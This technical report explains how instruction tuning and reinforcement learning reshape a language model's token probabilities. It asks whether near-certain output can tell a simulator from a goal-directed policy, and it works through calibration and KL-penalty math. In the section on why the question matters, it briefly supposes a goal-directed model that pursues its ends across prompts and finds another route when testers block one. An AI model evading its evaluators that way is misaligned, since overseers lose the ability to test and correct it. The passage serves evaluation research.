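# Token probabilities after instruction tuning, and whether output can distinguish a simulator from a goal-directed policy

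## How a language model produces probabilities, and what post-training changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of them. Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Nearly all the models the public uses have then gone through post-training, a term that *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applies to instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and other kinds of fine-tuning.

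One can read a base model's probabilities as forecasts of how a document continues. Post-training changes these probabilities, often pushing one option close to 1 and the rest close to 0. Researchers have argued since 2022 about what the changed probabilities still mean and whether they show anything about the kind of system that produces them.

### From raw scores to probabilities

For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, or logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

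$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user can set. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1.

Take the text "The capital of Australia is", and suppose that only three tokens could follow, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0.

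| Next token | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, which squares the ratio between any two probabilities. "Canberra" goes from 2.7 times as likely as "Sydney" to 7.4 times as likely. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and at very high T, all three probabilities approach one third.

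Software usually reports the logarithm of a probability, the log-probability. It is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones; at T = 1 the three tokens above have log-probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The example has an entropy of 1.20 bits at T = 1 and 0.64 bits at T = 0.5. The maximum for three tokens is 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one token is certain.

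### From one token to a whole answer

To write text by sampling, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token instead.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If "Canberra" has probability 0.665 and a full stop then has 0.90, the two-token answer has probability 0.60. Equivalently, the log-probabilities add. Small differences in token probability compound over a long answer. If each token in a particular 100-token answer has probability 0.70, the whole answer has probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a second sample will almost never repeat it. If each token has probability 0.99, the whole answer has probability 37%, so more than a third of samples would match it word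 for word.

What a user sees also depends on the sampling settings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 with "top-p" at 0.95. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the stated total, and discards the rest. In the Australian example, if the program applies the temperature first, "Canberra" and "Sydney" together reach 0.97, so the program drops "Melbourne". Estimating the model's probabilities from counts of sampled answers would then put "Melbourne" at zero, although the model gives it 9% at T = 1. Because such counts also depend on the settings, measuring the model alone requires the log-probabilities at T = 1.

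Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this, so much research on calibration (the agreement between stated probability and actual frequency) relies on them. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to reply with a single letter, take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and divide each by their sum. If the four letters have probabilities of 0.60, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens, the model's confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

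### The pre-training loss

Training adjusts the network's internal weights so as to lower a number called the loss. In pre-training the loss for a text of $N$ tokens is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that did in fact come next:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In the example, the model's loss at that position is 0.41 if the training text continues with "Canberra" and 2.41 if it continues with "Melbourne". Confident errors produce very large losses. Suppose that 70% of the documents with a certain opening continue one way and 30% another. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has an average loss of 0.61 at that point, the lowest possible. A model that assigns 0.99 to the more common continuation and 0.01 to the other has an average loss of 1.39.

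A model with a low loss is good at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want the model to know about the misconception, but they do not want it to assert the misconception as true in half of its answers to questions about it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the more general point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training is meant to close the gap between these two objectives.

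### What each stage of post-training trains on

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the canonical sequence as instruction tuning, then training a model of human preferences, then optimising against that model.

Supervised instruction tuning (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning) keeps the pre-training loss but changes the training text to pairs of a request and a good answer, often counting the loss only on the answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Today the demonstrations often come from another model. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, trained at this stage on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other language models.

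The tuned model's probabilities at this stage are still predictions of a kind, but of what a chosen demonstrator would write. Even here, developers may not make prediction their priority. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data. They still trained for 16 passes, because the extra training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers. They therefore accepted less accurate predictive probabilities in exchange for text people preferred, even before reinforcement learning began.

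Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human judgements of the model's own output to training. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of over 33,000 prompts. The developers used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. The reward model therefore contains an explicit probability, but it concerns the preferences of labellers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time in this project.

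The language model then writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts that come without example answers. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well after subtracting a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the supervised model's distribution. The core objective no longer includes the pre-training loss. Ouyang and colleagues put some of it back in their main models, as an extra term computed on ordinary pre-training text, because scores on several standard language tests had fallen.

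At this stage researchers begin to call the model a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains the convention that each token is an action and is added to the text so far. By that definition a base model is also a policy, since it maps a text to probabilities for the next token. A policy is goal-directed only if it selects actions for their consequences, which the definition does not require.

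Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of human comparison without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. Each training item contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues designed the loss to raise the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model, and to put the most weight on pairs that the current model orders wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it does not tie the probability of either answer to how often people would write it.

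When a program can check an answer, developers can do without human preferences. Lambert and colleagues named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and applied it after supervised tuning and DPO. They used 29,946 prompts, about half of them mathematics problems with known answers and the rest instructions with constraints that code can test. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and a wrong one earned 0. Their 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school arithmetic problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5%. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reproduces a very simple check from nanochat, a small open-source training program by Andrej Karpathy. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the true one and 0 if it does not, so the intermediate steps affect the reward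 only through the final answer.

Some developers now end post-training with checkable rewards and leave out RLHF. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that one such model skipped RLHF because every training prompt could be checked automatically and a learned reward model would have added noise. The order of stages also varies. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, with no supervised stage, then alternated supervised and reinforcement stages for its main R1 model. The last of these stages brought back preference rewards. The KL penalty is also optional. Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model had none.

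"Post-trained" models therefore have quite different training histories, and a finding about one recipe may not carry over to another. Base models have also changed. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of base-model training to prepare the model for post-training. Comparing a recent base model with its tuned version may thus miss part of the effect of tuning data, because the base model has already seen some of it.

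### Two questions from 2022

The writer janus raised both of this report's questions in a 2022 post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. The model gave nearly the same answer each time on prompts where a base model's samples varied widely, and janus asked, "does it even still make sense to think of its outputs as 'probabilities'?" janus also observed that the model behaved more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator, a system that continues a text as the process that wrote it plausibly would, but did not yet know the significance of this observation. janus first attributed the behaviour to RLHF. According to a later correction to the post, which cited several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, so the questions concern post-training more broadly.

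How tuning changes probabilities matters to anyone who uses them as a measure of confidence. Xiao and colleagues point to legal and healthcare analysis, where decisions depend on how sure a prediction is. A clinic's software might, for example, refer an answer to a doctor whenever the model's probability is under 90%. If tuning has moved most answers above that threshold, both right and wrong, few will reach the doctor, and the clinic couldn't tell from the output that anything had changed. But if the tuned probabilities still rank answers from more to less reliable, the clinic could keep the system and move the threshold.

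Whether a model is a simulator or a goal-directed policy affects how to test it. A harmful answer from a simulator is evidence mainly about the document or character that the prompt set up, and a different prompt should produce different behaviour. A goal-directed policy would pursue the same end under many prompts and might find another route when testers block one, so good behaviour on a sample of prompts would be less reassuring. If near-deterministic output could distinguish the two, evaluators would have a simple test that needs only the log-probabilities. If it cannot, evaluators who rely on it could see goals in a model that has merely learned a narrow style of answer, or miss goals in a model whose output is varied.

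## What a token probability could be a probability of

In the invented example from the last section, a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.665 after the words "The capital of Australia is". The number could be a forecast of what a document contains, a degree of belief about Australia, the chance that a policy takes a certain action, or how often the program will print "Canberra". These readings share the same arithmetic but differ in the kind of fact that would make 0.665 a mistake. If the number describes a policy or a bare frequency, there may be no such fact.

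### Four readings of one number

As a forecast, 0.665 is a claim about documents. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model's task as estimating which tokens are likely to come next, assuming that the text so far comes from the same distribution as the public text on the internet. The forecast is right if 66.5% of the documents in that population that reach "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra". If the true share is 40%, the forecast is too high, even though Canberra is the capital. A forecast of this kind needs a stated population, because the share will differ between encyclopaedias and school essays.

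The number could be the model's credence, or degree of belief, that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Canberra either is the capital or isn't, so the answer can't refute a single credence between 0 and 1, but many credences can be checked together: if a model gives 66.5% to each of a thousand claims and only 400 are true, its credences are too high. Much research evaluating language models relies on this reading. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) lists three common ways to measure a model's credence: asking the model for a percentage, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and giving it a prompt such as "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and reading off the probability of "True".

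Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably measures a credence, even if models have credences. Users can change the output probabilities by changing the temperature, while a belief would presumably sit in the model's weights. Measuring at the training temperature, usually 1, and without top-p sampling largely solves that problem. A harder problem is that the model assigns probabilities to tokens, while beliefs concern propositions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats the step from next-token probabilities to strength of belief as the main obstacle to speaking of a model's credences at all. The two can differ simply because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" only 0.30 because it gives another 0.65 to answers that begin "It is Canberra" or "The city of Canberra", and almost nothing to any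 other city.

In a policy, 0.665 is the probability that the system takes an action, here writing "Canberra". Nothing outside the system has to happen 66.5% of the time. A goalkeeper who dives left for 60% of penalties isn't predicting that 60% of them will go left, though whether his strategy is good depends on where the kicks go. A policy's probabilities can be criticised if different ones would earn more reward or serve users better, but not for failing to match a frequency.

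Philosophers describe this contrast as one of direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire specifies how the world should change. The essay *Direction of fit* applies the distinction to language models and finds base models mostly belief-like, since they were trained only to fit text. Chat models are less clear. If a chat model refuses to discuss a topic, the refusal could be described as a desire to avoid it, or as a strong expectation that the Assistant, the character the model plays by default, never discusses it. The essay treats these explanations as equivalent, and they do lead to the same probabilities on a single prompt. But they differ about what counts as an error. If genuine transcripts showed the Assistant discussing the topic, the expectation would be mistaken and should change, whereas the desire would have no reason to.

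On the remaining reading, a token probability is simply a frequency. If a program samples at T = 1 from the full distribution, it will print "Canberra" in about 66.5% of a long series of runs. This frequency can't be wrong, though people can estimate it badly from too few samples or with the wrong settings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) starts from this cautious position. It keeps the model fixed, treats the output as a distribution over verbal responses to a designed prompt, and treats a probability about the world as something the researcher still has to infer. The design includes the instruction, the order of the evidence and the answers the prompt permits, so the same evidence can produce different frequencies when the design changes.

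### Possible worlds and simulators

janus developed the forecast reading into a picture of what happens when a base model writes at length. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a prompt to a base model is a "window into possible worlds". The prompt leaves many facts open, such as who is writing, in what kind of document, and what has happened before the text begins. Each sampled continuation settles some of them. If $w$ stands for one way of filling in these hidden facts, the forecast for a token $x$ is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible the prompt makes each one:

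$$p(x \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{prompt})\; p(x \mid w, \text{prompt})$$

Suppose 70% of documents that begin "Police came to the house on Tuesday night to investigate a" are detective stories and 30% are news reports. The next word is "murder" with probability 0.20 in the detective stories and 0.05 in the news reports. For anyone who can't tell which kind of document this is, the correct forecast for "murder" is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.155, even though this is too low for detective stories and too high for news reports.

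If the program samples "murder" and appends it, the probability of a detective story rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.140/0.155, or about 90%. Learning only that the word was not "murder" would have lowered it to 66%. The model predicts every later token from the updated mixture, and after a few more sentences the text will usually fit only one kind of document. Samples from a base model can therefore each be coherent yet differ greatly from one another.

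Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. No object was fixed at the start, and each reply only narrowed the set of possible objects.

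The formula is an identity that holds for any distribution over hidden facts and tokens, so it is not evidence that the network stores a list of worlds. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its possible characters internally. The formula also allows forecasts close to 1. When the facts that the prompt leaves open do not affect the next token, as in the second half of a long word, an accurate forecaster should be nearly certain.

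Shanahan and colleagues credit janus with the idea of a simulator. They use the word for the base model together with the sampling loop and the user interface, and they call the characters this system produces simulacra. The text a simulator continues can come from a person, a coin, a weather station or a quarrel between two people in a novel. A burglar in a story may want to escape, but the system writing the story will have her arrested if such stories usually go that way. Shanahan and colleagues therefore attribute apparent beliefs and goals to the character and none to the simulator. Their claim is about the base model before any reinforcement learning, so it doesn't establish what a post-trained model is.

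*Heads or Tails* (2025) gives a formal condition for a language model to simulate a fair coin for a particular observer. The condition holds if, once the model's outputs are mapped to the coin's states, their distribution equals the coin's for the inputs the observer can supply. In the paper's successful example, the model gives "Heads" and "Tails" a probability of 0.5 each after "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin". A model that did this after "flip a coin" but gave "Heads" 0.9 after "toss a coin" would fail for an observer who used both phrases.

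This condition, like the general definition of a simulator, concerns output and not the method that produces it. A model can predict text well without following the process the writer used. Someone who writes "2,021 = 43 × 47" may well have multiplied 43 by 47, but a model that reads from left to right processes 2,021 first and has to find its factors to predict what follows.

The definition also does not specify which process the system simulates, and this matters for post-trained models. A model that answers every question in nearly the same words is a poor simulator of the varied people who write on the internet, but it could still be an accurate simulator of one very repetitive writer.

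### Why log loss rewards honest forecasts

The forecast reading of a base model rests on a property of its training loss. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a rule proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating the probability she actually believes, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a higher expected penalty. The log loss used in pre-training is strictly proper. If an event has true probability $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, her expected loss is

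$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this function is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = p$. The function curves upwards everywhere, so its minimum is there. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same proof in terms of a reward to maximise.

In the police example, the true probability of "murder" is 0.155, and a model that assigns it 0.155 has an expected loss of 0.431. A model that treated the text as certainly a detective story would assign 0.20 and have an expected loss of 0.438. One that treated it as certainly a news report would assign 0.05 and have an expected loss of 0.508. Log loss thus penalises a model for settling on one kind of document while the text still fits more than one.

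Some familiar measures lack this property. The misclassification rate counts only whether the outcome the forecast favoured occurred, so it gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score. Dimitriadis and colleagues classify it as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that no forecast does better than an honest one, but many dishonest forecasts do equally well.

Log loss is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. This suits language modelling because a training text shows exactly one next token at each position. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a proof that every proper, local scoring rule is equivalent to log loss.

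The main objection to log loss is that its penalty has no upper limit when an event judged nearly impossible occurs. The economist Reinhard Selten complained that it makes calling a very improbable event impossible "an unforgivable sin". Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a solar flare forecasting contest in which the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite average log loss, while Trinity College Dublin's had an unremarkable 0.587. Yet the Korean forecasts were slightly better by the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A base model should therefore keep some probability on odd continuations that people occasionally write.

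Strict propriety concerns expected loss under the true distribution, but a network trains on a finite sample, where it can lower its loss by becoming too confident about examples it has already seen. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in an image classifier. Late in training, the classifier's log loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. It got better at picking the right label but worse at estimating how likely it was to be right. Similarly, InstructGPT's answers improved after its loss on held-out demonstrations had stopped falling.

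### Calibration and informativeness

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ is the right answer and $\hat{P}$ is the probability the system assigned to its answer. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

No finite test can check every value of $p$ separately, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence. Within each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

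$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of right answers and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
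| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075. On average, the model's confidence misses its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't make a forecast useful. The model in the table is right 70 times out of 100. A second model that gave the same answers, each with a confidence of 0.70, would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The clinic in the earlier example, which sends doubtful answers to a doctor, would have to send all of them or none. Log loss reflects this difference. The model in the table has an average loss of 0.53, and the second model would have 0.61, so the model in the table scores better even though it is miscalibrated.

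Dimitriadis and colleagues separate these effects by splitting an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the constant forecaster's loss, 0.61. Discrimination is how much lower the loss would be if the model gave each of its two groups the correct probability (0.90 and 0.50), which is 0.10. Miscalibration is the extra loss from stating 0.95 and 0.60 instead, which is 0.02. The average score is therefore 0.02 − 0.10 + 0.61 = 0.53. A simple rescaling could remove the model's miscalibration, but rescaling can't give the constant forecaster any discrimination, because that forecaster assigns 0.70 to every answer.

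Calibration also depends on which outcome the probability is compared with. If half of all people believe a misconception, a probability of 0.5 can be well calibrated as a forecast of whether the next writer will assert it, but badly calibrated as a credence that it is true. Published calibration figures for language models usually compare probabilities with whether answers are correct, so they test the probabilities as beliefs. A base model could do badly on such a test and still forecast text perfectly.

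### The readings on four kinds of prompt

For a factual question, the forecast, the belief and the policy can all differ. Wagner and Abend (2025) illustrate this in *Express Your Doubts* with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Always predicting heads is right 60% of the time, while predicting heads in a random 60% of cases and tails in the rest is right only 52% of the time. A predictor who wants to be right should therefore say "heads" with probability 1 while believing that the probability of heads is 0.6. Similarly, a model that is unsure of someone's date of birth should give its best guess every time if its aim is accuracy.

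Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers who compare a tuned model's output probabilities with its accuracy and find it overconfident are making a category error, because the two numbers were never supposed to match. Their argument answers the charge of overconfidence, but it doesn't help a user decide how far to trust an answer. It also doesn't show that the probabilities are useless for this purpose. Real training falls short of the ideal predictor, and a model may still put less probability on the answers it tends to get wrong, though only measurement can show whether it does.

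The wording of a prompt can change how a token probability should be read, even for the same model. In an example that Wagner and Abend discuss, the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", and the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If a prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided it is the most common continuation. This applies to base models too, since people who answer such questions mostly try to be right. A base model would still give some probability to other answers, because writers differ in what they know and, as Wagner and Abend acknowledge, people often add randomness to their predictions.

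An open story has no true continuation, so under the belief reading a token probability could only express a belief about the text itself. Under the forecast reading, the standard is the range of ways in which writers continue such an opening. Rewarding a policy for the quality of single stories gives it no incentive to match that range, since a reader who sees only one story has no reason to object if the policy writes the same excellent story every time. Concentrated output on story prompts is therefore an error under the forecast reading, at least if the forecast is about human writers, but not under the policy reading.

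When a user asks for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the correct forecast depends on who is supposed to be answering. janus noted in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that people are probably biased when they pick numbers, so a good forecast of a human answer would be uneven too. janus therefore also tried prompts in which the answerer reports the roll of a fair die, where a good forecast has to be even. The belief reading again hardly applies to the plain request, because no number exists to hold beliefs about until the model writes one. The policy reading usually has no target frequency, but here the request supplies one, since the user has in effect asked for 1% on each number.

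Token probabilities are hardest to interpret when a question asks for the model's own opinion. If a base model is asked which season it likes best, its probabilities should reflect the many people who might be answering. One sample could prefer spring and the next autumn, and neither would be the model's own view. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a base model has any authentic voice apart from the characters it plays. On the belief reading, the answer would have to report some fact about the model. Keeling and Street are reluctant to count such self-reports as evidence, because models learn to mimic human language by mechanisms unlike those behind human speech.

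Suppose a tuned model answers "autumn" with probability 0.99. This could be an accurate forecast of what the Assistant says or a policy of saying it. The two are very hard to separate here because, while a forecast about human writers can be checked against human documents, the model itself wrote most of the documents that show what the Assistant says. *Direction of fit* points out that a predictor enters this kind of loop whenever it has to predict text it generated. A probability of 0.99 also doesn't show that the model is goal-directed.

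### Forecasts of text and forecasts of the world

Wagner and Abend object that a base model's probabilities, which seem to have the clearest meaning, forecast only text. People mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom say that a banana is yellow. Writers can also be wrong. Using figures from a 2022 survey of American adults, Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers that the Earth is round 80% of the time, that the Earth is flat 10% of the time, and that the model isn't sure 10% of the time. These answers could accurately forecast what people say, but the model would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat.

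*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) provides a basis for a reply. It agrees that these systems are models of text, but adds that predicting text ideally requires simulating everything that produces it, including the physical world, fictional worlds, the writer's mind and the intended reader. In the possible-worlds formula, facts about the world belong to $w$. For example, predicting the next entry in an astronomer's table of eclipses well requires tracking the moon's motions, because the entries depend on them.

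Wagner and Abend's own analysis shows when this reply succeeds. If the prompt establishes that someone saw a coin land and always reports truthfully what he saw, the text forecast and the event forecast coincide. The two forecasts therefore differ because of how people report, and a prompt can narrow the gap by specifying a careful reporter. If the outcome is still unknown, the forecasts coincide only if the writer's estimate is correct and he names each outcome as often as he thinks it will occur. A writer who wants to be right will instead always name the more likely side, so even a perfect forecast of his words would not reveal the odds.

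The reply is also weaker for actual models than for ideal ones, because the loss rewards knowledge of the world only where it helps to predict the training text. The training text gives no evidence of a fact that writers never mention or always misreport in the same way. Facts can also change after training ends. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. When asked for the current champions, it names France, who won in 2018. That answer is a good prediction of text from the period its training data covers, but it is false by the time a user reads it.

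## Why training for reward pushes probabilities toward certainty

If supervised tuning fully succeeded, a model's probabilities would still be forecasts. After fully successful reinforcement learning, they would also depend on the reward, and a modest difference in expected reward can raise an answer's probability from 60% to almost 100%.

### Imitating demonstrations

Supervised tuning still uses log loss, so the best tuned model is still a forecaster, but it now predicts what the people who wrote the demonstrations would write. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues regard this kind of tuning as essentially continuous with pre-training, provided that the new data resemble the pre-training data.

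### Maximising reward alone

Reinforcement learning without a penalty maximises the average reward of the model's own answers. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers, A and B. A is right for 60% of them, but the model cannot distinguish these from the rest. For each question, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to A being right and 0.4 to B, and it initially answers in those proportions. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering A has an expected reward of 0.6 and answering B has 0.4.

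If the model answers A with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Expected reward rises linearly with $q$, the probability of answering A, and is highest at $q = 1$. Even if the expected rewards were 0.501 for A and 0.499 for the alternative, the best policy would answer A every time. Expected log loss, by contrast, is lowest when $q$ equals the true probability.

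Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that better rewards or more thorough exploration would not prevent it, because even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the optimal policy would still produce only the single best text.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when several correct answers tie for the highest reward, any distribution over them is optimal, whether it spreads probability evenly or puts it all on one answer. The training process determines which distribution the policy ends up with. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without a KL penalty collapses to whichever valid strategies had the highest probability at the start. One likely reason is that training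 can reinforce only answers the model writes, so it reinforces common correct answers more often than rare ones.

*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, describes a model whose output collapsed even though countless texts tied for the highest reward. The reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Repeating the word earned nothing extra, yet the model converged on a narrow range of texts that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

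### Adding a KL penalty

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution $\pi$ has moved from the starting distribution $\pi_0$:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the model puts probability on answers that were unlikely at the start. The penalised objective is the average reward minus $b$ times this divergence, where $b$ is a weight that the developer chooses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the total at 1, gives

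$$r(y) - b\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{b}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, $Z$ cancels, and the optimum adds the difference in reward, divided by $b$, to the starting log odds:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{b}$$

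In the illustration, the log odds of A start at log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The expected rewards differ by 0.2, so at $b = 0.1$ the optimum adds 0.2/0.1, or 2. The log odds become 2.405, which gives A a probability of 0.917.

| Penalty weight b | Probability of answering A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.529 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.583 |
| 0.02 | 0.99997 | 0.600 |
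| No penalty | 1 | 0.600 |

At $b = 0.1$, a model that always answered A would earn 0.600 and lose 0.051 to the penalty, for a net score of 0.549. The optimum earns slightly less but has a smaller penalty, so its net score is higher, at 0.558.

The belief is the same in every row of the table. A is still right for 60% of the questions, and that figure enters the calculation as an input. Someone who knows $b$ and the reward, and knows that the model started by answering in proportion to its beliefs, can recover the belief $p$ by solving

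$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{b}$$

If $b = 0.1$, an output probability of 0.917 corresponds to a belief of 0.60. Someone who wrongly took $b$ to be 0.2 would infer a belief of 0.67, or 0.55 if they took it to be 0.05. The size of the reward matters just as much, because only the ratio of reward to $b$ enters the formula. With 10 points for a right answer, as in the training that Lambert and colleagues describe, $b = 0.1$ has the same effect as $b = 0.01$ with 1 point.

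### The same target in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same optimum. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how its loss follows from the formula above. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(y) = b \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + b \log Z$$

The reward model in RLHF treats the gap between two answers' rewards as the log odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second. DPO writes each reward in terms of the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training and a normalizing constant, $Z$. Both answers to a prompt have the same $Z$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The predicted preference then depends only on how much each answer's log-probability has changed, and DPO fits these changes to the human choices with log loss.

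DPO therefore trains a forecast of labellers' choices. Recovering it requires comparing the tuned model's log probabilities with the starting model's and multiplying the difference by $b$. The tuned probabilities alone can be very different from the forecast. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 73% of labellers prefer the first, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. At $b = 1$, the optimal policy writes the first answer 73% of the time when it writes either. At $b = 0.1$, it is about 22,000 times as likely to write the first answer as the second.

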